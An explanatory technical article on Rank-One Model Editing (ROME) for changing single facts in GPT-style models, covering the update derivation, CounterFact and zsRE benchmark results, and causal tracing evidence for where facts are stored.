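# Rank-One Model Editing and the limits of locating and overwriting facts in language models

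## Stored facts, model weights and how edits are scored

Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) is a method for changing a single fact in a trained language model by altering the model's weights, the numbers set during training. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced it with the example of the Space Needle, an observation tower in Seattle. GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters, completes "The Space Needle is located in the city of" with "Seattle". After ROME makes a single change to one matrix in one layer, the model answers "Paris" instead. A good edit also carries over to other wordings of the question, and the model still places other Seattle landmarks in Seattle.

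Researchers disagree about whether the method finds the place where the model had stored the fact, and whether the edit replaces "Seattle" with "Paris" in the weights or only keeps "Seattle" from reaching the output. Nearly all the evidence comes from open models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters and may not apply to much larger systems.

Researchers who study model editing represent a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Space Needle, located in, Seattle). A prompt states the subject and relation, and the model predicts the object next. An edit keeps the subject and relation but changes the object, for example from Seattle (the original object) to Paris (the edited object).

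### Inside a transformer

A transformer, the design behind GPT-2 and its successors, first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its output is a probability for every token in its vocabulary (about 50,000 for GPT-2) of coming next. In between, the model keeps one vector for each token of the input, a list of 1,600 numbers in GPT-2 XL, and passes these vectors through 48 layers. Each layer adds two contributions to the vector *h* at each position:

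h(after the layer) = h(before the layer) + attention output + MLP output

Since layers only add, the vector at any depth is the token's starting vector plus all earlier outputs. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. Whatever a layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it, for instance by adding its negative, and the paper reports hints that some components do this. A later layer can therefore cancel an answer without any change to the weights that produced it.

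Attention copies information between tokens' vectors, and in GPT-style models it copies only from earlier tokens to later ones. In the Space Needle prompt, the model predicts the city from the vector of the last word, "of". That word itself contains no information about the Space Needle, so attention has to copy that information from the subject's tokens.

The MLP layer (multilayer perceptron, also called the feed-forward layer) works on each position separately and has two matrices:

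MLP output = W_proj · σ(W_fc · x)

Here *x* is the normalized vector from the stream. W_fc, the up-projection, expands it to about four times its length (from 1,600 to 6,400 numbers in GPT-2 XL). The function σ then reduces negative numbers to zero or close to it. W_proj, the down-projection, is the matrix ROME edits. It returns the vector to its original length, and the layer adds the result to the stream.

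### The MLP layer as a memory

The choice of that matrix builds on *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020), which interprets each MLP layer as a large set of memory cells. Each cell pairs a key, which is a row of the first matrix, with a value, which is the matching vector in the second. The dot product of the input and the key determines the cell's coefficient, and the layer's output is the sum of the values weighted by their coefficients. In this interpretation, a key detects a pattern in the preceding text, and its value favours the tokens that tend to follow that pattern.

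They tested this on one small model with 16 layers and 247 million parameters, trained on Wikipedia text. For 160 randomly chosen keys, they retrieved the 25 training passages that activated each key most strongly and gave them to graduate students in language processing. The students found at least one recurring pattern for every key. One key in layer 13 responded to text that ended in a time range, and another in layer 16 responded to text about television shows.

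The evidence on values was weaker. Geva and colleagues turned each value into a ranking of tokens and checked whether its top token matched the token following the passage that most strongly activated the key. This almost never happened in the first ten layers, but the rate rose to 3.5% of cells in the upper layers, thousands of times the 0.0004% expected by chance. A typical input also activated between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 cells in a layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top token matched none of its cells' top tokens. If facts behave like other predictions, an editor should not expect to find "Seattle" in one cell. The view that the layer retrieves knowledge through keys and values has nonetheless lasted, and *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still presents it as one interpretation.

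Meng and colleagues treated the whole matrix W_proj as the memory, rather than single cells. In work on ROME, the "key" is the whole vector that enters W_proj at the last token of the subject, and the "value" is the vector that the matrix returns for it. One matrix can store many such pairs if training has set its entries so that it maps each key to a vector close to its value. Because the pairs share these entries, similar keys get similar values, and a change made for the Space Needle can also affect anything with a similar key.

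### Rank and singular values

A rank-one matrix is the product of one column vector and one row vector. For example, the column (1, 2) times the row (3, 4) gives a matrix with rows (3, 4) and (6, 8), both multiples of (3, 4). The rank of a matrix is the smallest number of rank-one matrices that add up to it. The down-projection in GPT-2 XL has 1,600 rows and 6,400 columns, a little over ten million entries, and its rank can be as high as 1,600. A rank-one update can change every entry, but it takes only 8,000 numbers to specify, 1,600 for the column vector and 6,400 for the row vector.

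Call the column *u* and the row *vᵀ*. For a key *k* the updated matrix returns

(W + u vᵀ) k = W k + (vᵀk) u

The update shifts the output only along *u*, by an amount that depends on how closely *k* aligns with *v*. A key at right angles to *v* produces the same output as before. Anyone who knows *u* and *v* can subtract the update to recover W.

Someone who has only the edited matrix needs a way to take it apart, and the standard one is singular value decomposition. It writes any matrix as a sum of rank-one parts,

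W = σ₁ u₁ v₁ᵀ + σ₂ u₂ v₂ᵀ + σ₃ u₃ v₃ᵀ + …

The vectors u₁, u₂, … have length one and are at right angles to each other, and so are the v's. The singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ σ₃ … give the size of each part, in descending order. Keeping only the first k terms of the sum gives the closest possible matrix of rank k. A rank-one update that is large compared with the rest of the matrix will show up near the top of the list, while a small one gets mixed into the other parts. The method needs only the weights. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) applies it to a model's output matrix without running the model on any text.

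### The logit lens

Researchers can also look for a fact in the residual stream while the model is using it. After the last layer, the model normalizes the stream vector and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which gives every token a score called a logit. The model then converts the logits to probabilities. The logit lens, which the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist proposed in 2020, applies the same steps to the vector from an earlier layer. On the Space Needle prompt, it would show the layer at which "Seattle" becomes the highest-scoring token.

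The logit lens works reasonably well on GPT-2 and badly on some other models. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that for BLOOM and the smallest OPT model, the lens often returned the input token itself in more than half of the layers. For GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens's average output differed from the model's own by 4 to 5 bits at most layers. For comparison, the outputs of a small and a large Pythia model differed by 0.0068 bits. They proposed the tuned lens, which trains a small correction for each layer so that early vectors fit the final step.

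ROME edits middle layers, and *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) describes the logit lens's failure at those layers as well documented. *PatchLens* (2026) adds that later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10, and that information the model later uses may never rank first. The absence of "Seattle" from the logit lens's output is therefore weak evidence that the model has lost it.

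### Other ways to change a fact

People want to edit large models because they are expensive to train and their knowledge goes out of date (Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli, 2024, *Rebuilding ROME*). The simplest method is fine-tuning, which continues training on the new statement but risks damaging other knowledge. Knowledge Editor and MEND train an auxiliary network to turn the training signal for one new fact into a weight change. This network makes an edit in about a tenth of a second, compared with about two seconds for ROME on GPT-2 XL, but must first be trained for hours or days. SERAC stores edits in an external memory, while GRACE and WISE add memory modules to the model and leave its original weights unchanged. A user can also write the new fact into the prompt, but the edit lasts only while the text stays there. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) classes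 ROME as a locate-then-edit method, which first determines where a fact is stored and then computes a weight change for that place. Meng and colleagues offered ROME as a tool for studying how models store knowledge and did not intend it for large-scale use.

### zsRE and CounterFact

Most of the scores in this literature come from two benchmarks. One is zsRE (zero-shot relation extraction), a question-answering set that earlier editing papers had used. Meng and colleagues took 10,000 records from it, each with a true statement to insert, a rewording of that statement and an unrelated question. For example, one record gives 1958 as the year the Panzer 58, a Swiss tank, was commissioned, and its unrelated question is about the end of the Wave Hill walk-off, a strike in Australia.

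Asking an unrelated question turned out to be a poor way to detect damage from an edit. GPT-2 XL answered 24.2% of these questions correctly before any edit, and between 23.2% and 24.9% after edits by seven different methods. The damage falls mostly on neighbouring subjects, which randomly drawn questions seldom involve.

Meng and colleagues built CounterFact to detect that damage and to make the edits harder. Each of its 21,919 records contains a false statement, so the model usually starts out giving the edited object a lower probability than the true one. One record moves Gazi University from Ankara to Glasgow. It includes two paraphrases, such as "Gazi University is headquartered in", and ten neighbourhood prompts about other institutions in Ankara, such as the Turkish Historical Society, which the edited model should still place in Ankara.

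| Measure | Prompts | A case passes on zsRE if | A case passes on CounterFact if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | The prompt used for the edit | The edited object is the most probable answer | P(edited object) > P(original object) |
| Generalization | Rewordings of that prompt | The edited object is the most probable answer | P(edited object) > P(original object) |
| Specificity | zsRE: an unrelated question. CounterFact: similar subjects that share the original object | The correct answer is the most probable one | P(original object) > P(edited object) |

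Each score is the share of cases that pass. Other papers call efficacy "reliability" and specificity "locality". CounterFact's overall score is the harmonic mean of efficacy, generalization and specificity, which a single low score pulls down more than it would an ordinary average. Plain fine-tuning of GPT-2 XL scored 100% for efficacy, 87.9% for generalization and 40.4% for specificity. The ordinary average of those is 76.1, and the harmonic mean is 65.1.

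On CounterFact, an edit passes if the model gives the edited object a higher probability than the original one, even if the original remains likely. Suppose that after an edit from Seattle to Paris, the model gives Paris 6%, Seattle 5% and Chicago 40%. The edit passes, although the model would answer Chicago. Unedited GPT-2 XL already passes 22.2% of the efficacy cases, because in those cases it gives the false object a higher probability than the true one. Meng and colleagues also report magnitude, the average difference between the two probabilities, which can be small even when most cases pass. MEND's edits to GPT-2 XL passed 65.4% of the paraphrase cases, but the edited object led the original by only 12.2 percentage points on average across all cases, including failures.

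Later papers often score the generated answer instead, and the score depends heavily on how that answer is generated. Many use teacher forcing, which *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) describes as feeding the model the question together with the correct answer and reading off all its predictions in one pass. If the answer is "Horacio Coppola", the model predicts "Coppola" with "Horacio" already in front of it, even if it would have started with a different name on its own. Many evaluations also cut the output to the length of the correct answer, so anything the model would have written after that point isn't scored.

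Yang and colleagues removed both aids, let the models generate freely until they stopped, and had another language model judge the answers. They tested six editing methods on three models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, though MEND would not run on one of them. Average efficacy fell from 96.5% to 55.7% on CounterFact and from 95.6% to 43.8% on zsRE. A corrected version of ROME declined less than most methods. On CounterFact with Llama-2-7b-chat, it fell from 99.6% to 83.6%, while GRACE fell from 99.8% to 1.3%, mainly because its models produced the right answer but then kept generating and made errors. This is a much harder test of whether an edit works, but the judge is given only the question, the target and the model's answer, so an edited model that outputs "Paris" passes whether or not its weights still store "Seattle".

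## How a rank-one edit changes a weight matrix

ROME edits W_proj, the down-projection matrix of one MLP layer, to change its output for the vector that enters it at the last token of the subject. In GPT-2 XL, Meng and colleagues edited layer 18, which they chose with an experiment called causal tracing (covered in the next section). Once the layer and token are fixed, computing the edit is mostly linear algebra. If the subject is the Space Needle, the edited matrix should return a different vector for it, with its other outputs changed as little as possible.

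### A matrix as a linear associative memory

The idea goes back to 1972, when Kohonen and Anderson each described how a matrix can store pairs of vectors. Suppose the keys k₁, k₂, … have length one and are at right angles to each other. Then the matrix

W = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + …

returns exactly v₁ for k₁, v₂ for k₂ and so on, because the product of two different keys is zero and all the other terms vanish. Adding v\*k\*ᵀ stores a new pair, and the old pairs stay intact as long as k\* is at right angles to every earlier key. Each pair takes up one rank-one term of the sum, which is why Meng and colleagues describe individual memories as "rank-one slices of parameter space". Such a memory is full once it holds as many pairs as a key has coordinates. For W_proj in GPT-2 XL that is 6,400.

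The keys in a language model are not at right angles, and there are far more than 6,400 of them. Kohonen's solution was to give up exact recall and accept the matrix with the smallest total error. Put all the keys side by side as the columns of a matrix K, and the values as the columns of V. The best memory is the W that minimizes

‖WK − V‖²

which is the squared distance between what the matrix returns and what it should return, added up over all pairs. Setting the derivative to zero gives the condition

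W KKᵀ = V Kᵀ

The product KKᵀ, written C from here on, is a 6,400 × 6,400 matrix in GPT-2 XL. Its entries describe how large each coordinate of the keys tends to be and which coordinates tend to be large together.

Bau, Liu and colleagues (2020) turned this theory into an editing method for image generators in *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model*. When a user copied a rider's helmet onto one horse's head, a change to a single layer made the generator draw hats on other horses too. Another edit made trees grow out of church towers. The layers they edited had nonlinear steps after the matrix multiplication, so they had to search numerically for part of the update. In a transformer's MLP layer, nothing nonlinear follows W_proj before its output joins the residual stream, so a formula gives the whole update.

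### Deriving the update

The edited matrix W' must return v\* for k\* exactly. Among all the matrices that do so, ROME takes the one with the smallest error on the stored pairs:

minimize ‖W'K − V‖² subject to W'k\* = v\*

The standard way to solve a problem like this is with a Lagrange multiplier. This adds the constraint to the quantity being minimized, multiplied by an unknown vector Λ that has one entry for each of the 1,600 coordinates of v\*:

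L = ½‖W'K − V‖² − Λᵀ(W'k\* − v\*)

At the minimum the derivative with respect to W' is zero, so

W'C = VKᵀ + Λk\*ᵀ

The original matrix satisfies WC = VKᵀ. Subtracting one equation from the other leaves

(W' − W) C = Λk\*ᵀ

The stored values V have dropped out, which is convenient, since nobody has a list of them. Multiplying by the inverse of C gives the update rule:

W' = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ

The constraint now determines Λ. Applied to k\*, the new matrix returns Wk\* + Λ · (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*, and this has to equal v\*. The factor (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\* is a single number, so

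Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

In this formula, Wk\* is the matrix's output for the subject before the edit, and v\* − Wk\* is the change the edit has to make. The column Λ is that change, scaled so that the constraint holds exactly. The row (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ determines how much of the change each input receives. Multiplying by C⁻¹ shrinks the parts of k\* that lie along directions where ordinary keys are large.

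Bau and colleagues point out that this row depends only on the key and on C. An edit that moves the Space Needle to Paris and one that moves it to Rome therefore have the same row and differ only in the column. Every row of the update matrix is a multiple of this vector, and *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models* (2026) uses that to recover the key from an edited model. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) uses the rank-one form to identify the edited layer.

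An editor still needs C, which Meng and colleagues estimated by running the model on full Wikipedia articles and recording the key at every token, not only at names, until they had 100,000 keys. They used the average of kkᵀ instead of the sum in the derivation, which doesn't change the edit because a constant factor in C cancels between the row and the denominator of Λ. The edit also uses the inverse of C, which exists in GPT-2 XL only if the sample contains 6,400 linearly independent keys. C has to be estimated only once per layer, since later edits can reuse it.

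The derivation assumes that W is the best least-squares memory for some set of pairs, which looks doubtful because OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict text and never solved such a problem. Gupta, Sajnani and Anumanchipalli (2024) avoid this assumption in *A Unified Framework for Model Editing*. They instead minimize ‖W'K − WK‖², which keeps the matrix's outputs on ordinary keys close to what they were, and the solution is the same formula.

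Algebra therefore guarantees that the formula can write a new pair into any matrix, whether or not the matrix stores facts, but experiments are needed to show whether the model then behaves as if the fact had changed. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024) applied the formula to a model of 2.8 billion parameters that has neither attention nor MLP layers. They tried editing three different matrices in each layer, using the first 2,000 records of CounterFact. Edits to any of the three could score well over a range of early and middle layers, though edits to one kind of matrix generalized poorly in early layers.

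### A worked example

A two-by-two matrix is enough to see what C does. Let W be the identity, which returns every key unchanged. Suppose ordinary text produces the key (1, 0) four times for every time it produces (0, 1). Adding up kkᵀ over these five keys gives

C = [[4, 0], [0, 1]]

The edit should make the matrix return v\* = (1, −1) for the key k\* = (1, 1). The calculation has four steps:

1. The matrix now returns Wk\* = (1, 1), so the change needed is v\* − Wk\* = (0, −2).
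2. The inverse of C is [[0.25, 0], [0, 1]], so C⁻¹k\* = (0.25, 1).
3. The denominator is (0.25 × 1) + (1 × 1) = 1.25.
4. Dividing gives Λ = (0, −2) / 1.25 = (0, −1.6).

The update is the column (0, −1.6) times the row (0.25, 1):

Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ = [[0, 0], [−0.4, −1.6]]

Adding it to the identity gives W' = [[1, 0], [−0.4, −0.6]]. The table shows what happens to four keys.

| Key | Output before | Output after | Size of the shift |
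|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), the edited key | (1, 1) | (1, −1) | 2 |
| (1, 0), common | (1, 0) | (1, −0.4) | 0.4 |
| (0, 1), rare | (0, 1) | (0, −0.6) | 1.6 |
| (4, −1) | (4, −1) | (4, −1) | 0 |

The edited key gets exactly the output it should, and the rare key's output shifts four times as far as the common key's. A simpler update would use k\* itself as the row, giving [[0, 0], [−1, −1]]. It also sends (1, 1) to (1, −1), but it shifts the outputs of both ordinary keys by 1, for a total squared error of 5 over the five keys in the text. ROME shifts the common key's output less and the rare key's more, which reduces the total to 4 × 0.4² + 1.6² = 3.2, the minimum for any update that meets the constraint.

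The edit doesn't change the output for the key (4, −1), because that key is orthogonal to (0.25, 1), the row of the update, even though its dot product with the edited key is 3. An edit affects each input in proportion to the input's dot product with this direction, C⁻¹k\*. The change in output is always along v\* − Wk\*, so any other key that overlaps with C⁻¹k\* gets the same change, scaled up or down, and reversed if the dot product is negative.

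### How far an edit reaches

The same calculation works for any key k. The edit changes the output by

p · (v\* − Wk\*), where p = (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk / (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*

The coefficient p is 1 for the edited key. In the example, it is 0.2 for the common key, 0.8 for the rare one and 0 for (4, −1). Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024) use this coefficient in *Knowledge in Superposition* to examine whether an edit can leave unrelated facts completely unchanged. This is possible only if p is 0 for the keys of all those facts. Their keys would have to be at right angles to the edited key after whitening, a rescaling that stretches and squeezes the space until the keys spread equally in every direction.

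Hu and colleagues measured p between the keys of different facts in models from the GPT-2, GPT-J, Pythia, Llama-2, Llama-3 and Llama-3.1 families. In every layer they examined, p averaged zero and most values were very close to it, but the distribution had heavy tails, so a minority of pairs overlapped much more than the rest. Overlap was smaller in larger models. They attribute it to superposition, in which a model packs more features into a space than the space has dimensions, so the features' directions can be only nearly perpendicular. Given this distribution of overlaps, a single edit should leave most other facts almost untouched and noticeably disturb a few.

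The formula keeps the disturbance as small as possible on average. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) explains that if the keys follow a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance C, ROME's update minimizes the variance of the extra output that the edit adds. But the average is over all tokens in a sample of Wikipedia, and very few of them name towers in Seattle. A landmark that resembles the Space Needle could therefore have a key with a large p and still contribute almost nothing to C.

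CounterFact's neighbourhood prompts test for this kind of damage, because Meng and colleagues expected subjects that share the original object to lie close to the edited subject in the model's internal space.

### Finding the key and the value

In the example, k\* and v\* were given. For a real fact, ROME has to compute both from the model before it can apply the formula.

**Step 1: the key.** The model reads a short text that ends with the subject, and ROME records the vector that enters W_proj at the subject's last token. This vector varies with whatever precedes the subject, because attention in the earlier layers has already copied information from there. A key taken from one text would fit that text best. ROME therefore averages over several:

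k\* = (1/N) · [k(x₁ + s) + k(x₂ + s) + … + k(x_N + s)]

Here s is the subject, and each x is a random prefix generated by the model. The main text of the 2022 paper gives 50 prefixes of 2 to 10 tokens, but the implementation appendix gives 20, ten with 5 tokens and ten with 10. The exact number seems to matter little. The overall CounterFact score on GPT-2 XL was 89.2 with either 20 or 60 prefixes. Adding ten prefixes of 50 tokens raised it to 89.3, and using no prefixes lowered it to 86.1.

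The relation does not affect this step, because each token in a GPT-style model attends only to itself and earlier tokens. The vector at the end of "The Space Needle" is the same whether the rest of the sentence is about its city, its height or its architect, so an edit to the city changes the matrix's output for all three. Only the choice of v\* can confine the effect to the city.

**Step 2: the value.** ROME has no table in which to look up the vector for "located in Paris", so it searches for one. It takes a vector z of 1,600 numbers and substitutes it for the MLP layer's output at the subject's last token, then lets the remaining layers run as usual. The weights stay fixed during the search. Gradient descent changes only z, and it tries to make the following sum small:

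average of −log P(edited object | x + prompt) + KL divergence on "{subject} is a"

The first term averages over the random prefixes and is small when the model gives "Paris" a high probability after each version of the prompt. The second term uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, to compare the model's predictions after "Space Needle is a" with and without z. If z made the model continue with "perfume" where it used to continue with "tower", the divergence would be large. Meng and colleagues call this kind of damage essence drift.

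The search takes at most 20 steps and stops early if the total loss falls to 0.05. If the KL term were zero at that point, the edited object would have a probability of about 95%.

Neither term includes Seattle. Its probability after the prompt falls because the probability of Paris rises and the two cannot add up to more than one. A vector with no information about Seattle would satisfy the search, but so would one in which the signal for Paris is stronger than the signal for Seattle. The MLP layers above and below also keep adding their own outputs, which the edit doesn't directly change. The method therefore doesn't determine whether an edit removes the old answer or outweighs it, and a later section covers the experiments on this.

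The protection against essence drift is also fairly weak, since it uses only a single prompt. One CounterFact record changes the developer of the video game *Sonic Drift 2* to Microsoft. After this edit, GPT-2 XL wrote in one continuation that Microsoft had used the game for years "as a standard for Microsoft Office", but in another it still treated the subject as a game. GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, tended to do better than GPT-2 XL at preserving what kind of thing the subject was. Meng and colleagues suggest that its larger memory may be the reason.

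In the third step, ROME uses k\* and v\* to compute Λ and adds the rank-one matrix to W_proj, leaving all other weights unchanged. The key that a prompt produces will be close to the average k\* but not equal to it, so the edit carries over to a new context to the extent that p is near 1. Meng and colleagues' released code departs slightly from the formula by mixing the averaged key with one taken from the prompt alone. In *Rebuilding ROME*, Gupta and colleagues traced sudden failures of edited models to this mismatch, which matters most when someone makes many edits in a row.

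### The results of 2022

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on 7,500 CounterFact records with GPT-2 XL and on 2,000 with GPT-J. They compared it with two kinds of fine-tuning that changed the MLP weights of one layer. Plain fine-tuning put no limit on the changes, while constrained fine-tuning kept every weight within a small distance of its original value (0.0005 for GPT-2 XL). They also ran MEND on both models.

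| Model | Method | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 | 30.5 |
| GPT-2 XL | Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 | 65.1 |
| GPT-2 XL | Constrained fine-tuning | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 | 66.9 |
| GPT-2 XL | MEND | 99.1 | 65.4 | 37.9 | 57.9 |
| GPT-2 XL | ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 | 89.2 |
| GPT-J | No edit | 16.3 | 18.6 | 83.0 | 23.6 |
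| GPT-J | Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 96.6 | 10.3 | 25.5 |
| GPT-J | Constrained fine-tuning | 99.6 | 47.9 | 78.6 | 68.7 |
| GPT-J | MEND | 97.4 | 53.6 | 53.9 | 63.2 |
| GPT-J | ROME | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 | 91.5 |

Unedited GPT-2 XL already fails 21.9% of the neighbourhood prompts, so an edit's effect on specificity is the drop from the unedited model's score. ROME lowered specificity by 2.7 points in GPT-2 XL and 4.1 in GPT-J, while plain fine-tuning lowered it by 37.7 and 72.7. Constrained fine-tuning did much less damage to neighbours, but its edits failed on more than half of the paraphrases. Only ROME did well on both specificity and paraphrases. On the paraphrases in GPT-2 XL, ROME made the new object 62.7 percentage points more probable than the original on average, so most of its successes were not narrow.

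Training an editing network on CounterFact didn't close the gap. A version of MEND that Meng and colleagues trained this way passed 97.0% of the paraphrase cases in GPT-2 XL but only 5.5% of the neighbourhood cases, because it also gave the new answer for almost every similar subject.

ROME compares less favorably with other methods on zsRE, the easier benchmark, and was not the best method there. Over 10,000 records, its edits to GPT-2 XL scored 99.8% for efficacy and 88.1% for paraphrases, compared with 99.6% and 82.1% for plain fine-tuning. A version of MEND trained on zsRE questions reached 99.3% on paraphrases, though ROME needs no such training.

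These comparisons test whole methods, so they don't isolate the effect of the rank-one formula. The fine-tuning baselines learned from the edit prompt alone, without random prefixes or a KL term. For plain fine-tuning of GPT-2 XL, Meng and colleagues also used layer 1, which had performed best in a trial on 50 records. The prefixes can't account for much of ROME's lead, since leaving them out lowered its score by only about 3 points. It is harder to tell how much the other differences contribute.

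Later experiments have reproduced the scores fairly closely. In *Rebuilding ROME*, Gupta and colleagues ran the released code on 5,000 records, again one edit at a time, and obtained 99.9% efficacy, 96.4% generalization and 75.8% specificity for GPT-2 XL. For GPT-J, generalization was 96.3% and specificity was 75.8%, each about 3 points lower than in 2022. In *A Unified Framework for Model Editing*, Gupta and colleagues tested a corrected version, r-ROME, on 1,000 records with Llama-2-7B and obtained 100.0%, 96.7% and 80.8% on the same three measures. The method also works on smaller models. GPT-2 Medium, with 345 million parameters, had an overall score of 87.4 after ROME edits.

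All these CounterFact figures come from comparing two probabilities. ROME's efficacy is lower on the stricter test described earlier, in which the model generates text freely.

### What the edited models wrote

Meng and colleagues also examined longer text generated by the edited models. One edit changed the physicist Pierre Curie's field to medicine in GPT-2 XL. The ROME-edited model then completed a sentence about Curie's collaborators with the physician Joseph Lister, and elsewhere it credited Curie with the first vaccine. It still gave astronomy as the field of another physicist, Robert Millikan, as it had before the edit, while the models edited with MEND and Knowledge Editor changed his field to medicine too. After an edit that changed Liberty Island's location from New York to Scotland, the ROME-edited model wrote that the island's surroundings included Loch Lomond.

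The edit doesn't mention Loch Lomond, so the model must have combined the new location with what it had already learned about Scotland, rather than just repeating a phrase. However, the authors picked these examples.

A small study with human raters gives somewhat better evidence. Fifteen unpaid volunteers compared text from GPT-2 XL edited with ROME, edited with constrained fine-tuning and left unedited. They made 150 judgements of consistency and 150 of fluency across 50 different edits. They were 1.8 times more likely to rate ROME's text as more consistent with the inserted fact than the fine-tuned model's, but 1.3 times less likely to rate it as more fluent.

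The automatic measure of fluency, which falls when a text becomes repetitive, was nearly the same for the two methods (621.9 for ROME and 621.4 for constrained fine-tuning), so the readers evidently noticed something it does not capture. One edit made Shanghai the twin city of Tirana, the capital of Albania. All three raters found ROME's passage, which was about China and its economy, the most consistent with the edit, but they preferred the fine-tuned model's passage for its language.

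The consistency result would mean more if the volunteers had also seen text from plain fine-tuning, which generalizes much better than constrained fine-tuning and would have been harder to beat. Constrained fine-tuning fails on most paraphrases, so text that only touches on the subject often won't reflect the edit.

### One fact, in one direction

ROME edits a single fact at a time. Its derivation requires one key to map to one value and preserves everything else only on average. A second edit to the same matrix shifts the result of the first in proportion to the overlap between their keys. MEMIT, AlphaEdit and r-ROME are meant to allow more edits, and a later section compares them.

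An edit also works in only one direction. Meng and colleagues give the example of "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", which need two separate edits. This is because a prompt for the landmark in Seattle doesn't contain the Space Needle's name, so the key for that name never enters the edited matrix. The matrix receives keys from other words, and its output for those keys changes only if they overlap with C⁻¹k\*.

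Meng and colleagues tested facts about named subjects and did not investigate logical, spatial or numerical knowledge. They warn that an edited model makes up plausible details with no basis in evidence, as it did with Curie's vaccine. Partly for this reason, they recommend against relying on language models for facts in critical settings.

"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" presents ROME mainly as an experiment on how models store knowledge. If a middle MLP layer holds facts about a subject as key-value pairs, then writing a new pair into it should change the fact in many contexts and leave other subjects alone. The CounterFact scores fit that prediction. But the formula can write a pair into any matrix, so the scores are evidence of where the fact was stored only if edits elsewhere work less well.

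## What it means to locate a fact

When researchers say that a language model's knowledge of the Space Needle's city is "located" in a middle MLP layer, they may be making any of three claims. The weakest is that a particular state (the vector for one token after one layer) carries the information while the model computes its answer. A stronger claim is that the layer's weights store the link between the Space Needle and Seattle. The third, which is the one that matters for editing, is that this layer is a good place to change the answer to Paris.

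Evidence for one of these claims doesn't necessarily support the others. For example, a telephone line carries a conversation without storing it, and someone could change what the listener hears by interfering at almost any point along it. Meng and colleagues argued for all three claims in 2022. Their evidence about states came from causal tracing, and their evidence about weights came from comparing ROME's scores when it edited different layers.

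### Causal tracing

In causal tracing, researchers damage a model's input and then repair one internal state at a time, to see which repairs bring the right answer back. The model processes the same prompt in three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown", and the researchers record every state and the probability of "Seattle".
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the starting vectors of the subject's tokens. The model loses much of the information about the subject, and "Seattle" becomes less likely.
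3. In the restored run, they add noise again but replace the state at one token and one layer with its copy from the clean run. The remaining layers then run as usual.

Two differences between these probabilities give the results:

total effect = P(clean) − P(corrupted)

indirect effect of a state = P(restored) − P(corrupted)

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which GPT-J assigns "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 in the clean run and 0.001 in the corrupted run, so the total effect is 0.922. If restoring one state raised the probability to 0.401, that state's indirect effect would be 0.4.

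The noise has to be strong, because noise at the standard deviation of the model's token vectors hardly changed the answers and left too little damage to repair. Meng and colleagues used three times that standard deviation and repeated each trace with ten noise samples.

"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" reports traces of 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL completed correctly. The average probability of the right answer fell from 27.0% in the clean run to 8.5% in the corrupted run, a total effect reported as 18.6 percentage points. States at two places had large indirect effects. One was the last token of the prompt in the upper layers, which is unsurprising because the model predicts the answer from that token's final vector. The other was the last token of the subject in the middle layers. Its effect peaked at layer 15, where restoring a single state recovered 8.7 points on average,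 almost half of the total effect. For what seems to be the same peak, the appendix gives an average probability of 15.0% after restoration, a recovery of only about 6.5 points.

To find out which part of the layer was responsible, Meng and colleagues restored only the MLP outputs or only the attention outputs. At the subject's last token, MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and attention outputs only 1.6. Attention had the larger effect at the last token of the prompt. These figures come from restoring ten neighbouring layers at once, because restoring a single layer's MLP or attention output had almost no effect. The tracing evidence therefore applies to about ten MLP layers together, while ROME edits only one.

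Restoring the state at an early layer gives all the layers above it a clean input, so its effect may come from MLP layers higher up. To test this, Meng and colleagues restored states again while holding the MLP outputs at that token at their corrupted values. States in the lowest layers lost their effect, but those in higher layers kept most of it. Freezing the attention outputs made no comparable difference. The MLP layers in between evidently contribute something necessary for the prediction.

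Some subjects do not follow the average pattern. For "Windows Media Player", the decisive states were at "Windows" rather than at the last word, and the word "Electric" made little difference to where GPT-2 XL placed the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric. ROME always takes its key from the last token of the subject, even when a different token was decisive in the trace.

Meng and colleagues did find the same overall pattern across models of different sizes, though, including GPT-2 models with fewer than a billion parameters, GPT-J, and GPT-NeoX, which has 20 billion. In GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, attention in the first layers had more influence at the subject's last token, and they suggest that attention weights may store more of the facts there.

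All these traces follow information about the subject. The words that state the relation, such as "is in downtown", are the same in all three runs, so the traces don't show where the model processes the relation. When Meng and colleagues also added noise to the token after the subject, the effects at the subject's last token became somewhat smaller but remained concentrated there.

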